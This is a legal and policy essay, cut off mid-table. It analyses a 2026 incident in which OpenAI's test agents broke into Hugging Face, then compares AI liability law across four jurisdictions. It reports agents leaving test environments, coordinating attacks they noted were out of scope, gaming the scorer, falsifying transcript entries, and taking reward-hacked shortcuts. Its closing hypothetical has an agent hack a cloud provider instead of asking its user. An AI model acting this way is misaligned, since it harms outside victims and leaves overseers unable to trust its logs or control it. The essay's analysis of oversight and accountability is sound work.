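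METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the same figures to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. The number of agents OpenAI had launched is less clear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter put the total at about 10,000, but the August report gives "tens of thousands". Even if the lower figure is correct, only 7 percent of the agents attacked Hugging Face, though many of the others may never have found the message board.

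OpenAI and the outside researchers also disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Painter told the senators that the intrusion was "just an offshoot" of this larger project.

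The outside researchers had unusually good evidence in more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. But the transcripts were so long that the researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free access to its models. They also acknowledge that, while writing and editing the report, they were aware that criticizing OpenAI harshly might discourage other companies from allowing similar investigations.

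### Three weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team noticed some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a software store inside OpenAI's research network | After an automatic alert, on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
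| 4–5 July | Used the store so heavily that it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the store down and fixed the weaknesses they had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again, by another route | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
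| 19–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert on the 19th, told Hugging Face on the 20th and made the incident public on the 21st |

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and staff could have stopped the test. In terms of Chin and colleagues' control loop, OpenAI sensed the problem but made the wrong decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises this alert, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

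In defence of the on-call staff, the June alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and nothing suggested that another company was in danger. Restarting the tests on 7 July is harder to defend, because staff had discovered two days earlier that agents under test had taken control of one of OpenAI's systems. Staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the agents had found those weaknesses themselves and could reasonably be expected to find more. OpenAI says that the importance of the message board was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

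No one has independently checked that explanation. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the warnings, so the only detailed account of who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, complained in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had redacted many important details. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley called the failure to take stronger action "reckless".

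OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role within a day of finding the connection. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". A victim who does not know about an intrusion cannot change passwords or check what was taken. How much OpenAI was at fault for the delay depends on when its staff found out about the breach. Once they knew, the agent's autonomy did not excuse further delay, because people were responsible for telling the victim.

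### Ferguson's view that agents are tools

On 25 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people. He regards this as an attempt to avoid liability for harm the companies caused. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes his example that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson added that "audit trails tell the real story", meaning that a company's logs would show people giving instructions and agents carrying them out.

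This describes the 2025 espionage campaign fairly well, because the hackers chose the targets and approved the attacks, but it does not describe the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI told its agents to exploit vulnerabilities in test software, and the logs show that they received this instruction and then attacked something else. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but still joined it.

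The logs may also be less reliable than Ferguson assumes. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts. Either way, a company that wants to rely on logs in court should keep them where its agents cannot change them.

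Ferguson's conclusion about liability does not depend on his description of the facts. The owner of a boiler may have to pay for the damage if it explodes, and a company may likewise have to pay if its agent does something that nobody told it to do. His dissent in the Rytr case, which concerned what a supplier must know about its customers, is consistent with this view because OpenAI was running these agents itself.

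### Whether "rogue" is accurate

The word "rogue" was in wide use by the time the Senate Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs Committee held its hearing, titled *Rogue AI* (2026). Some commentators reject the word, arguing that the agents never turned against their assignment because they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. These commentators say "rogue" suggests a rebellion and draws attention away from the company that set the test. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) uses the word but similarly describes a rogue agent as one that may "simply pursue its assigned goal using methods that exceed its authorized scope".

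Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, replies that it is misleading to stress that the agents kept their goal, because nobody chose the means. An agent that breaks into another company to pass a test is dangerous whatever it was trying to achieve.

The record only partly supports the claim about the goal. The agents were assigned to exploit a particular vulnerability, but they pursued a passing score. Almost any act can seem faithful to a goal that is described broadly enough. A student who steals the answers to an exam is still trying to pass it, but has abandoned the goal the teacher set, which was to answer the questions.

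Many agents also stopped concentrating on their own tasks. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents took part in experiments to help the group, even though this could have made them fail their own task. OpenAI says the messages between agents helped lead models to "deviate from their goal".

Häggström is right that nobody chose the means, but OpenAI had influenced them. It trains models by automatically rewarding them for completing tasks, and it found in its investigation that it had sometimes rewarded shortcuts of this kind. For example, it had told one agent to publish a post with a particular time on a test website. The website offered no way to set the time, so the agent gained control of the machine and changed the time directly. The automatic scoring counted this as a success. Attempts to get into off-limits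 systems became more frequent during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

OpenAI could also have given the agents clearer limits. After the incident, it repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In these preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level. If that result holds up, OpenAI was already giving its customers one of the most effective precautions. Telling a model not to attack other companies does not obviously make it worse at exploiting the software in the test, so the instruction may have been compatible with measuring the models' maximum ability.

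"Rogue" is therefore a fair description of the means, as long as it does not imply that OpenAI had no part in them. It may also affect whom readers blame, which experiments could test. The word does not establish that OpenAI lost control in the strict sense, because the company stopped the tests soon after the alert on 19 July and shut down the research model by 25 July. Under the UN panel's looser definition, OpenAI did lose control, because for nearly two weeks it could not reliably constrain agents that it did not know had escaped.

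Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions also give a mixed result. The agents did not track the relevant reasons, because they registered that Hugging Face was out of bounds and carried on. But the tracing condition is easier to satisfy here than in most cases involving agents, because OpenAI knew more than anyone else about how its models tend to fail and had the power to stop them.

### Intention under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

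The CFAA, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity, is the obvious statute for a break-in. Two of its requirements, access and lack of authorisation, look easier to meet here than in Amazon's case. Judge Smith ruled in that case that the user of an AI assistant is the one who accesses the computer. OpenAI ran its agents on its own systems with no customer involved, so only OpenAI could count as the user. Hugging Face had not authorised the access, and the agents used other people's login details.

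The Act is difficult to apply here because it covers someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew, at the time of access, why it was unauthorised. OpenAI did not notice when the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July.

The CFAA covers damage that someone causes recklessly, but only if that person first accessed the computer intentionally. Prosecutors also can't easily rely on the agents' intentions. American law can treat an employee's intention as the company's, but an AI agent is not an employee, and lawyers disagree about whether it has intentions at all.

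Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under current law. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to apply the same way to every technology. The Act seems too narrow here, although critics have usually attacked it for being too broad.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested that the senators take any of the long reports on the incident and replace the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution shows how serious the acts were, but it also adds the missing element, because an employee who did all this would have known that they were breaking into another company. Ohm recognises this problem, and much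 of his testimony was about how poorly both the civil and the criminal hacking laws fit autonomous agents.

He thinks other existing laws may work better, including state negligence and product liability law, and federal and state bans on unfair or deceptive practices. He still wants Congress to act, because he expects the courts to produce "a lot of confusing case law" otherwise. He asked senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would fall under such a rule only if Congress defined critical infrastructure broadly enough to include a site that hosts AI models.

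### Whether repeated incidents create knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the problem of intention can be overcome. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim not to have known it was possible. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argues, a company that carries on in the same way is at least acting knowingly.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Not all of these were break-ins, so the total overstates how often companies had seen agents break into systems.

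OpenAI attributes the July intrusion to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own timeline makes this less convincing. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task tried to break out to the internet. On 12 May, another left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 13 May, an agent used somebody else's login details to search for that file on Hugging Face. OpenAI pieced much of this together only afterwards, so the timeline is better evidence of what the company could have known than of what it did know.

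The number of agents strengthens Kajunju's argument. Suppose that each agent has a probability *p* of breaking into another company, and that a developer launches *n* agents that act independently. The probability of at least one break-in is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If *p* is one in 10,000, a developer that launches a single agent can reasonably expect no break-in. If it launches 10,000, the probability of at least one break-in is 63 percent, and with 30,000 it is 95 percent. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that agents act independently, whereas OpenAI's agents recruited one another. A company that tests agents on this scale may be almost certain that at least one will do something very unlikely for any single agent.

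But courts do not usually treat this kind of statistical knowledge as intention. A construction company that puts up enough tall buildings can be nearly certain that a worker will eventually die, but it does not kill that worker intentionally. A prosecutor would still have to connect someone at OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion, and general knowledge that agents sometimes escape is not enough to do that.

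Kajunju's argument would be stronger against a company that avoided finding out what its agents were doing, because American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer that turned off its monitoring after several escapes might fit that description. OpenAI's staff received the alerts and misjudged them, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate ignorance.

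Repetition matters more in a negligence case. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that foreseeability could become easier to argue if such incidents become more frequent. After July 2026, no large AI developer can plausibly claim that an agent breaking out of a test was unforeseeable.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin would solve the problem of missing intentions by using objective standards. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen, without needing to look for a state of mind. It could either require reasonable care or presume that someone who uses an AI agent intends the reasonably foreseeable results.

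A court applying the standard of reasonable care would have much to examine in OpenAI's conduct. It could ask whether a reasonable developer would have let the test continue on 27 June, or restarted it on 7 July with a model that was still finding ways around its limits. It could also ask why OpenAI left out instructions that it gave to its customers. The presumption about intention would be harsher, because it could turn the same carelessness into a hacking offence. That may be acceptable in a civil claim for damages, but in a criminal case the rule of lenity would be an obstacle, so Congress would probably have to write the presumption into the CFAA.

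The proposal known as "Operational Agency" would have courts examine the agent's behaviour more closely. It does not make the agent a legal person. It uses observable features of the system as substitutes for the mental states that the law normally looks for:

| What the court would examine | What it would stand for |
|---|---|
| Whether the system was pursuing a goal | Intention |
| Whether it predicted the results of its actions | Foresight |
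| Which safety limits its makers had built in | Reasonable care |

The court would then use this evidence to decide how far the people who built and ran the system were to blame. OpenAI's agents would score high on the first two features, since they planned for days and wrote down that the attack was out of scope. But this shows what the agents had registered, and OpenAI's staff had not read those passages at the time of the attack. A court would need a further argument to hold the staff responsible for something that only their software had predicted. The evidence about safety limits avoids this problem because people at OpenAI chose those limits.

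Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" could also become a legal test, in which a court would ask whether a person who did the same things would have broken the law. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, calls this the "Fictive Approach". LawAI doubts that judges and jurors could apply the test reliably, because AI agents can act in ways that people cannot.

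This difficulty could arise with the Hugging Face intrusion, where it is unclear whether the imaginary human should be one person who carried out the whole attack or 700 people who mostly made small contributions. If it is 700, jurors would have to decide how much each one knew from reading a board with more than 70,000 messages and files. LawAI prefers to give AI agents their own legal duties, so that a court could ask directly whether an agent had broken one. But an agent cannot pay damages, so the law would still need a rule making a company liable for the breach.

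### The lawsuit and the FTC investigation

On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. The group alleges that the Hugging Face intrusion broke the state's computer crime law, which Amazon also used against Perplexity. It wants an injunction that would prohibit OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the incident was serious but calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

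The California law helps LASST because it defines access broadly and generally requires a defendant to act "knowingly" rather than intentionally. But a claimant still has to explain what OpenAI knew on 11 July. OpenAI may also challenge LASST's right to sue, because the statute gives that right to owners and lessees of computers or data who have suffered a loss, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems rather than LASST's. If LASST won, the injunction would matter mainly for future incidents. A court could then ask whether OpenAI had done enough to obey it, which is easier to establish than whether anyone intended a particular intrusion.

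The FTC is using a law that does not require intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. The investigation became public at the end of September and reportedly covers the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments. METR's inclusion is surprising, since its staff investigated the intrusion and did not cause it.

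Ferguson would consider new legislation only if existing law on consumer protection and defective products proved inadequate. But the FTC may have difficulty meeting Section 5's requirement of substantial injury to consumers for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents took limited internal data from another business and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. The FTC would have a simpler case if a company had broken its promises about safety. Leading AI developers made safety commitments at the White House in the same week, and Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC to watch whether they keep them.

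Zweifel-Keegan also thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails amounts to an unofficial federal standard. To defend itself, a company would need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorised a task, which permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. Such records would also have clarified the PocketOS case, where it is still unclear which approval settings were on.

### Bills in Congress

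Hawley disagrees with Ferguson about the need for legislation. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing, which Altman had declined to attend. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley wants AI developers held to product liability standards. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a forthcoming bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their agents, and says this position puts Hawley at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

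Product liability fits this incident poorly. It normally applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, but OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and Hugging Face had not bought or used it. To cover the incident that prompted it, Hawley's bill would therefore have to include models that a company uses only internally. A better precedent might be the strict liability that American courts impose for blasting with explosives, which depends on the danger of the activity and applies whether or not the company has sold anything.

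Several senators worried that tighter rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said that lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, questioned whether China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely. The concern about helping China applies more to rules that would slow development than to liability for break-ins, because a company can avoid that liability by containing its tests better while continuing its research.

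Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in late July. According to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the bill would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order leading AI companies to shut down or restrict dangerous models, and to report incidents. Penalties could reach $20 million per violation. Companies would also have to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

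A kill switch would have made little difference to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and did so once it understood what was happening, a week after they had broken in. The duty to report incidents might have helped more. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the takeover it discovered on 5 July, someone outside the company could have questioned its decision to restart the tests. The duty could also have shortened the Australian government's wait, if the law covered victims abroad. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised a related concern that companies may never disclose many of their incidents.

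Even with a good reporting rule, somebody has to read the reports and investigate. Hugging Face notified law enforcement, and several state attorneys general have shown interest. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams argue that no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone who has examined the incident so far had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded to the warnings in May, June and early July, so the new body could start there.

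## Liability rules in California, the European Union, England and Singapore

Prosecutors may never establish what anyone at OpenAI intended when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone who only wants compensation can often avoid having to prove intent by suing for negligence or under a strict liability rule. These rules differ between legal systems, and a hypothetical case makes them easier to compare.

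A heating company tells an AI agent to cut its customers' energy use by a tenth over the winter and lets it adjust their thermostats. While one customer is away for a week in January, the agent detects that her home is empty and turns the heating off during a frost. The pipes burst, and the repairs cost 20,000 euros. Nobody had told the agent to turn any home's heating off completely, but it had no minimum temperature to maintain either.

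The heating company is the operator. It bought the agent from an agent maker, which had built it on a third company's model. The householder has a contract only with the heating company.

| Legal system | Easiest company to sue | Must she prove carelessness? | Best remaining defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The heating company | Usually | Nobody could have foreseen the shutdown |
| European Union | The agent maker, if the agent is new enough | No, but she must show a defect | The agent was not defective |
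| England and Wales | The heating company | Yes, unless the AI is part of a physical product | The company took reasonable care |
| Singapore | The heating company | Usually | The company took reasonable care |

### California

California has no general liability regime for AI. Under its ordinary rule, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes in an analysis of AB 316, people are responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The householder would sue the heating company for negligence, and would have to prove that a careful company would have set a minimum temperature or required someone to approve a shutdown in freezing weather.

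California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence to a claim for harm caused by AI. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill created, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's author calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

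It is certainly narrow. AB 316 does not make anyone strictly liable or change what a claimant has to prove, so the heating company could still argue that:

- it took ordinary care
- the agent did not cause the damage, for example because the pipes were corroded and would have burst anyway
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did
- the householder or another company was partly or wholly at fault
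- some other defence applies, such as that she sued too late

The barred defence is hard to distinguish from the foreseeability defence. The heating company cannot argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that the shutdown was unforeseeable, and its main evidence would be how independently the agent had acted. Courts will have to decide when the foreseeability argument merely restates the barred one. Either way, the defence looks weak here, because the company would know that pipes freeze and had told the agent to save energy.

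AB 316 also does not determine who pays. Each of the three companies can blame the other two but not the agent, and a jury would divide the fault among them much as in the PocketOS example. The householder need not wait for the companies to settle their shares, because California lets a claimant collect economic losses, such as repair bills, from any defendant who was at fault.

She could sue the agent's maker over a defective product, which might spare her from having to prove carelessness. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) explains that American law makes commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with defects in their design, manufacture or accompanying information. But Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that American courts have typically classified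 stand-alone software as a service, which puts it outside these rules, though this may be changing. A thermostat with the agent inside it would still be easier to classify as a product than an agent that the heating company rents by subscription.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The householder has better prospects in the EU, where software now counts as a product. The 2024 Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The previous directive, from 1985, defined products as movable things and electricity, and lawyers disagreed about whether that included software.

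The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which the EU corrected in May 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* gives both versions. The 1985 directive continues to apply only to products placed on the market before 9 December, so under the old wording neither directive would have covered a product that first went on sale that day. IMDA's Singapore paper, also from May 2026, still has the old date.

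The applicable rules depend on when the product was first sold, even if the accident happens later. If the agent maker first sold its agent in the EU in November 2026, the 1985 rules would still apply to damage from a frost in 2028. The article on dates does not mention updates, so courts may have to decide whether a major update turns an old agent into a new product.

#### Whom she can sue

The agent maker is the obvious defendant. The model is a component of the agent, so its developer may be liable too, but only if the model was defective and made the agent defective. If either company is outside the EU, the householder can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so she could demand the full 20,000 euros from any of them.

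The heating company is normally outside the directive, because merely using a product does not make a company its manufacturer. It would count as one if it had:

- put its own name or trademark on the agent and presented itself as the manufacturer
- developed the agent for its own use
- substantially modified the agent outside the original maker's control, and then put it into service

Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Telling a heating agent to save more energy would probably not qualify, but connecting an agent meant for office work to thousands of boilers probably would. The heating company could argue that the maker had consented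 to such connections, which would bring the change within the maker's control.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption might cover OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun and the gym agent. If the heating company had built its agent on exempt software, the householder could sue the company under the directive as manufacturer of the finished agent, but not the software's developer.

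#### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

The directive covers burst pipes in a home but not the same flood in an office. Most of the earlier cases also fall outside the list. PocketOS is a company and lost professional data. Jake Moffatt, the Lisbon colleague and the person on the gym's waiting list lost money or a place, without damage to property. Shambaugh would need a medically recognised psychological injury to qualify. Haykel describes how OpenAI's first agent, Operator, spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his authorisation. The directive would not cover this very ordinary kind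 of failure either.

In practice, the householder's insurer might pay for the repairs and then sue the agent maker in her place, which the directive allows.

#### Proving the defect

She has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and its likely effect on other products connected to it, such as a thermostat.

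The agent maker has the design documents and probably the logs, so the directive eases her task in stages:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The temperature record and the plumber's report might do.
2. The court orders the agent maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the agent maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if she shows an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, or a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage.
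4. Once the agent's defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. Burst pipes are typical of a heating failure in a frost.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

The agent maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It would probably argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the company had asked for lower energy use and got it. That argument targets the weakest point in the householder's case. She can answer that the agent's instructions came with an unstated limit that any heating engineer would have known, and that people are entitled to expect a heating agent to respect it.

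#### Defences that remain

If the agent was defective, its maker cannot reduce what it owes the householder by pointing to the heating company's careless instruction. The maker can only try to recover part of the money from the heating company afterwards. It also cannot rely on a contract term that excludes or limits its liability to her. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if she was herself at fault, for instance because she ignored several warnings that her home was too cold.

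Manufacturers can ordinarily escape liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within the manufacturer's control. A company that updates its agent after sale is therefore responsible for any defect the update introduces.

The model developer has a separate defence if the defect came from the agent's design or the agent maker's instructions. For example, if the model worked properly and the agent maker forgot to set a temperature limit, the model developer would not be liable.

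A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, an agent maker could hardly claim that nobody knew agents took unrequested steps, but it might still argue that no test could have revealed this particular one. Member states can limit the defence, so the outcome may depend on which member state the pipes burst in.

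#### The AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act would not compensate the householder. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026), a group of English lawyers pointed out that the Act contains extensive regulatory measures but does not address private-law liability. It imposes duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or models and market them under their own names, and on "deployers", which use AI systems professionally. In the heating case, the agent maker is the provider and the heating company is the deployer. Andrew was neither a provider nor a deployer, because he used an agent to book his own gym classes.

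The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers have to manage risks, document the system and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of heating, but it is debatable whether an agent that saves energy counts as a safety component.

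An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay could matter to the householder, because a breach of mandatory safety requirements would have been one way to obtain the presumption of a defect.

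She may still prefer to sue the heating company, which she knows and has a contract with. She would then have to rely on national law, which varies between countries. German contract law, for example, presumes that a party who broke a contract was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, describes as a fault-based framework for damage from an AI system's output, or from the absence of an output. It would have helped with such claims by giving claimants easier access to evidence and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. EU law therefore gives the householder considerable help in suing the company that made the agent, but almost none in suing the heating company that told it to save energy.

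### England and Wales

England has neither a statute like AB 316 nor a product liability law that clearly covers software. The most detailed guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published on 7 July 2026. The barristers who drafted it, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, deal only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but few cases have tested the subject. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. (He was one of the experts the drafters consulted.)

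The taskforce concluded that existing English law can generally deal with harm from AI. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that contract will usually be the main way of allocating liability within an AI supply chain. For the householder, that suggests a claim against the heating company. A company that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and English law restricts how far it can exclude liability for failing to do so. She would have to show that careful heating engineers would not have let an agent turn off a home's heating in a frost.

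She would have to prove negligence in a claim against the agent maker or the model developer. The taskforce considered careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general-purpose models. An agent sold for managing heating is a narrow application, so its maker is at greater risk of liability than the company that trained the model.

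Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's opinion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the system could do and how closely people supervised it, or should have. The phrase "of the kind" helps the householder because turning the heating down too far is the kind of mistake an energy-saving agent might make, even if nobody expected it to shut off the heating in this home on this night.

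The taskforce treated deliberate misuse differently. If a hacker had used the agent to freeze the house, the agent maker would probably not be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Its position would be roughly that of a knife manufacturer whose customer stabs someone. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the maker to be liable. For the 2025 espionage campaign, this approach is more favourable to Anthropic than the duty to monitor that Consumer Reports wanted.

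#### Acting through others

The heating company cannot be vicariously liable for the agent, as SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports. But if one of the company's engineers carelessly gave the agent its goal, the company would be vicariously liable for the engineer.

English law also recognises some "non-delegable" duties, which a company still owes after hiring someone else to do the work. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) gives the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool from another company. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. An employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is another example. A heating company's duty to a customer does not obviously belong in this group, so the company could argue that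 it had chosen a reputable agent and used it sensibly.

#### Strict liability for physical products

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce expected it to apply to AI only in fairly narrow circumstances. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that the Act covers damage to private property only if the AI is part of a physical product. The householder might therefore win without proving that anyone was careless if the agent was inside a thermostat, but she could not if it ran on a distant server and caused the same damage by sending the same commands to an ordinary thermostat.

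The taskforce accepted that if nobody was at fault and strict liability does not apply, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Here, the householder or her insurer would bear the loss. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, is reconsidering the product liability rules, including how they apply to software.

In a negligence claim, the defendants could still argue that the pipes would have burst anyway. If the system was too opaque, a court might be unable to tell what would have happened without a particular error. The defendants could also allege contributory negligence, which can reduce damages but not eliminate them. The taskforce's examples include failing to intervene when errors first appeared. It thought commercial users were more likely than private ones to be at fault in this way. A householder who was away from home had little chance to intervene.

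### Singapore

If Singapore law applied to a home in a colder country, the householder would again start with her contract with the heating company. Singapore's strict product liability covers only narrow categories, such as consumer goods that break specified safety standards, and the working group IMDA convened noted that it does not cover losses from AI. She would need to prove negligence against the agent maker and model developer.

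She would first have to show that they owed her a duty of care, which depends on foreseeability, the closeness of the relationship, and policy. The group thought this would be difficult even against a company well placed to prevent the harm, because a duty to everyone its agent might affect comes close to a duty to the whole world. The householder has a stronger case on this point than most outsiders, because a company that sells an agent for controlling home heating has the people who live in those homes in mind.

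#### Alice's agent

The group tested the law on an invented case. Alice uses a general-purpose agent and tells it to ask before any sensitive or high-impact step. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Her personal details are stored with a cloud company whose service is down, so the agent hacks into the company's servers to get them. The hack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen. The agent notes in its recorded reasoning that it would normally have asked Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

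The group considered what each party controlled and therefore what care might have required of it:

| Party | What it might reasonably have done |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed its remaining weaknesses |
| Supplier of the browser tool | Perhaps blocked sites known to be harmful, although its tool worked as intended |
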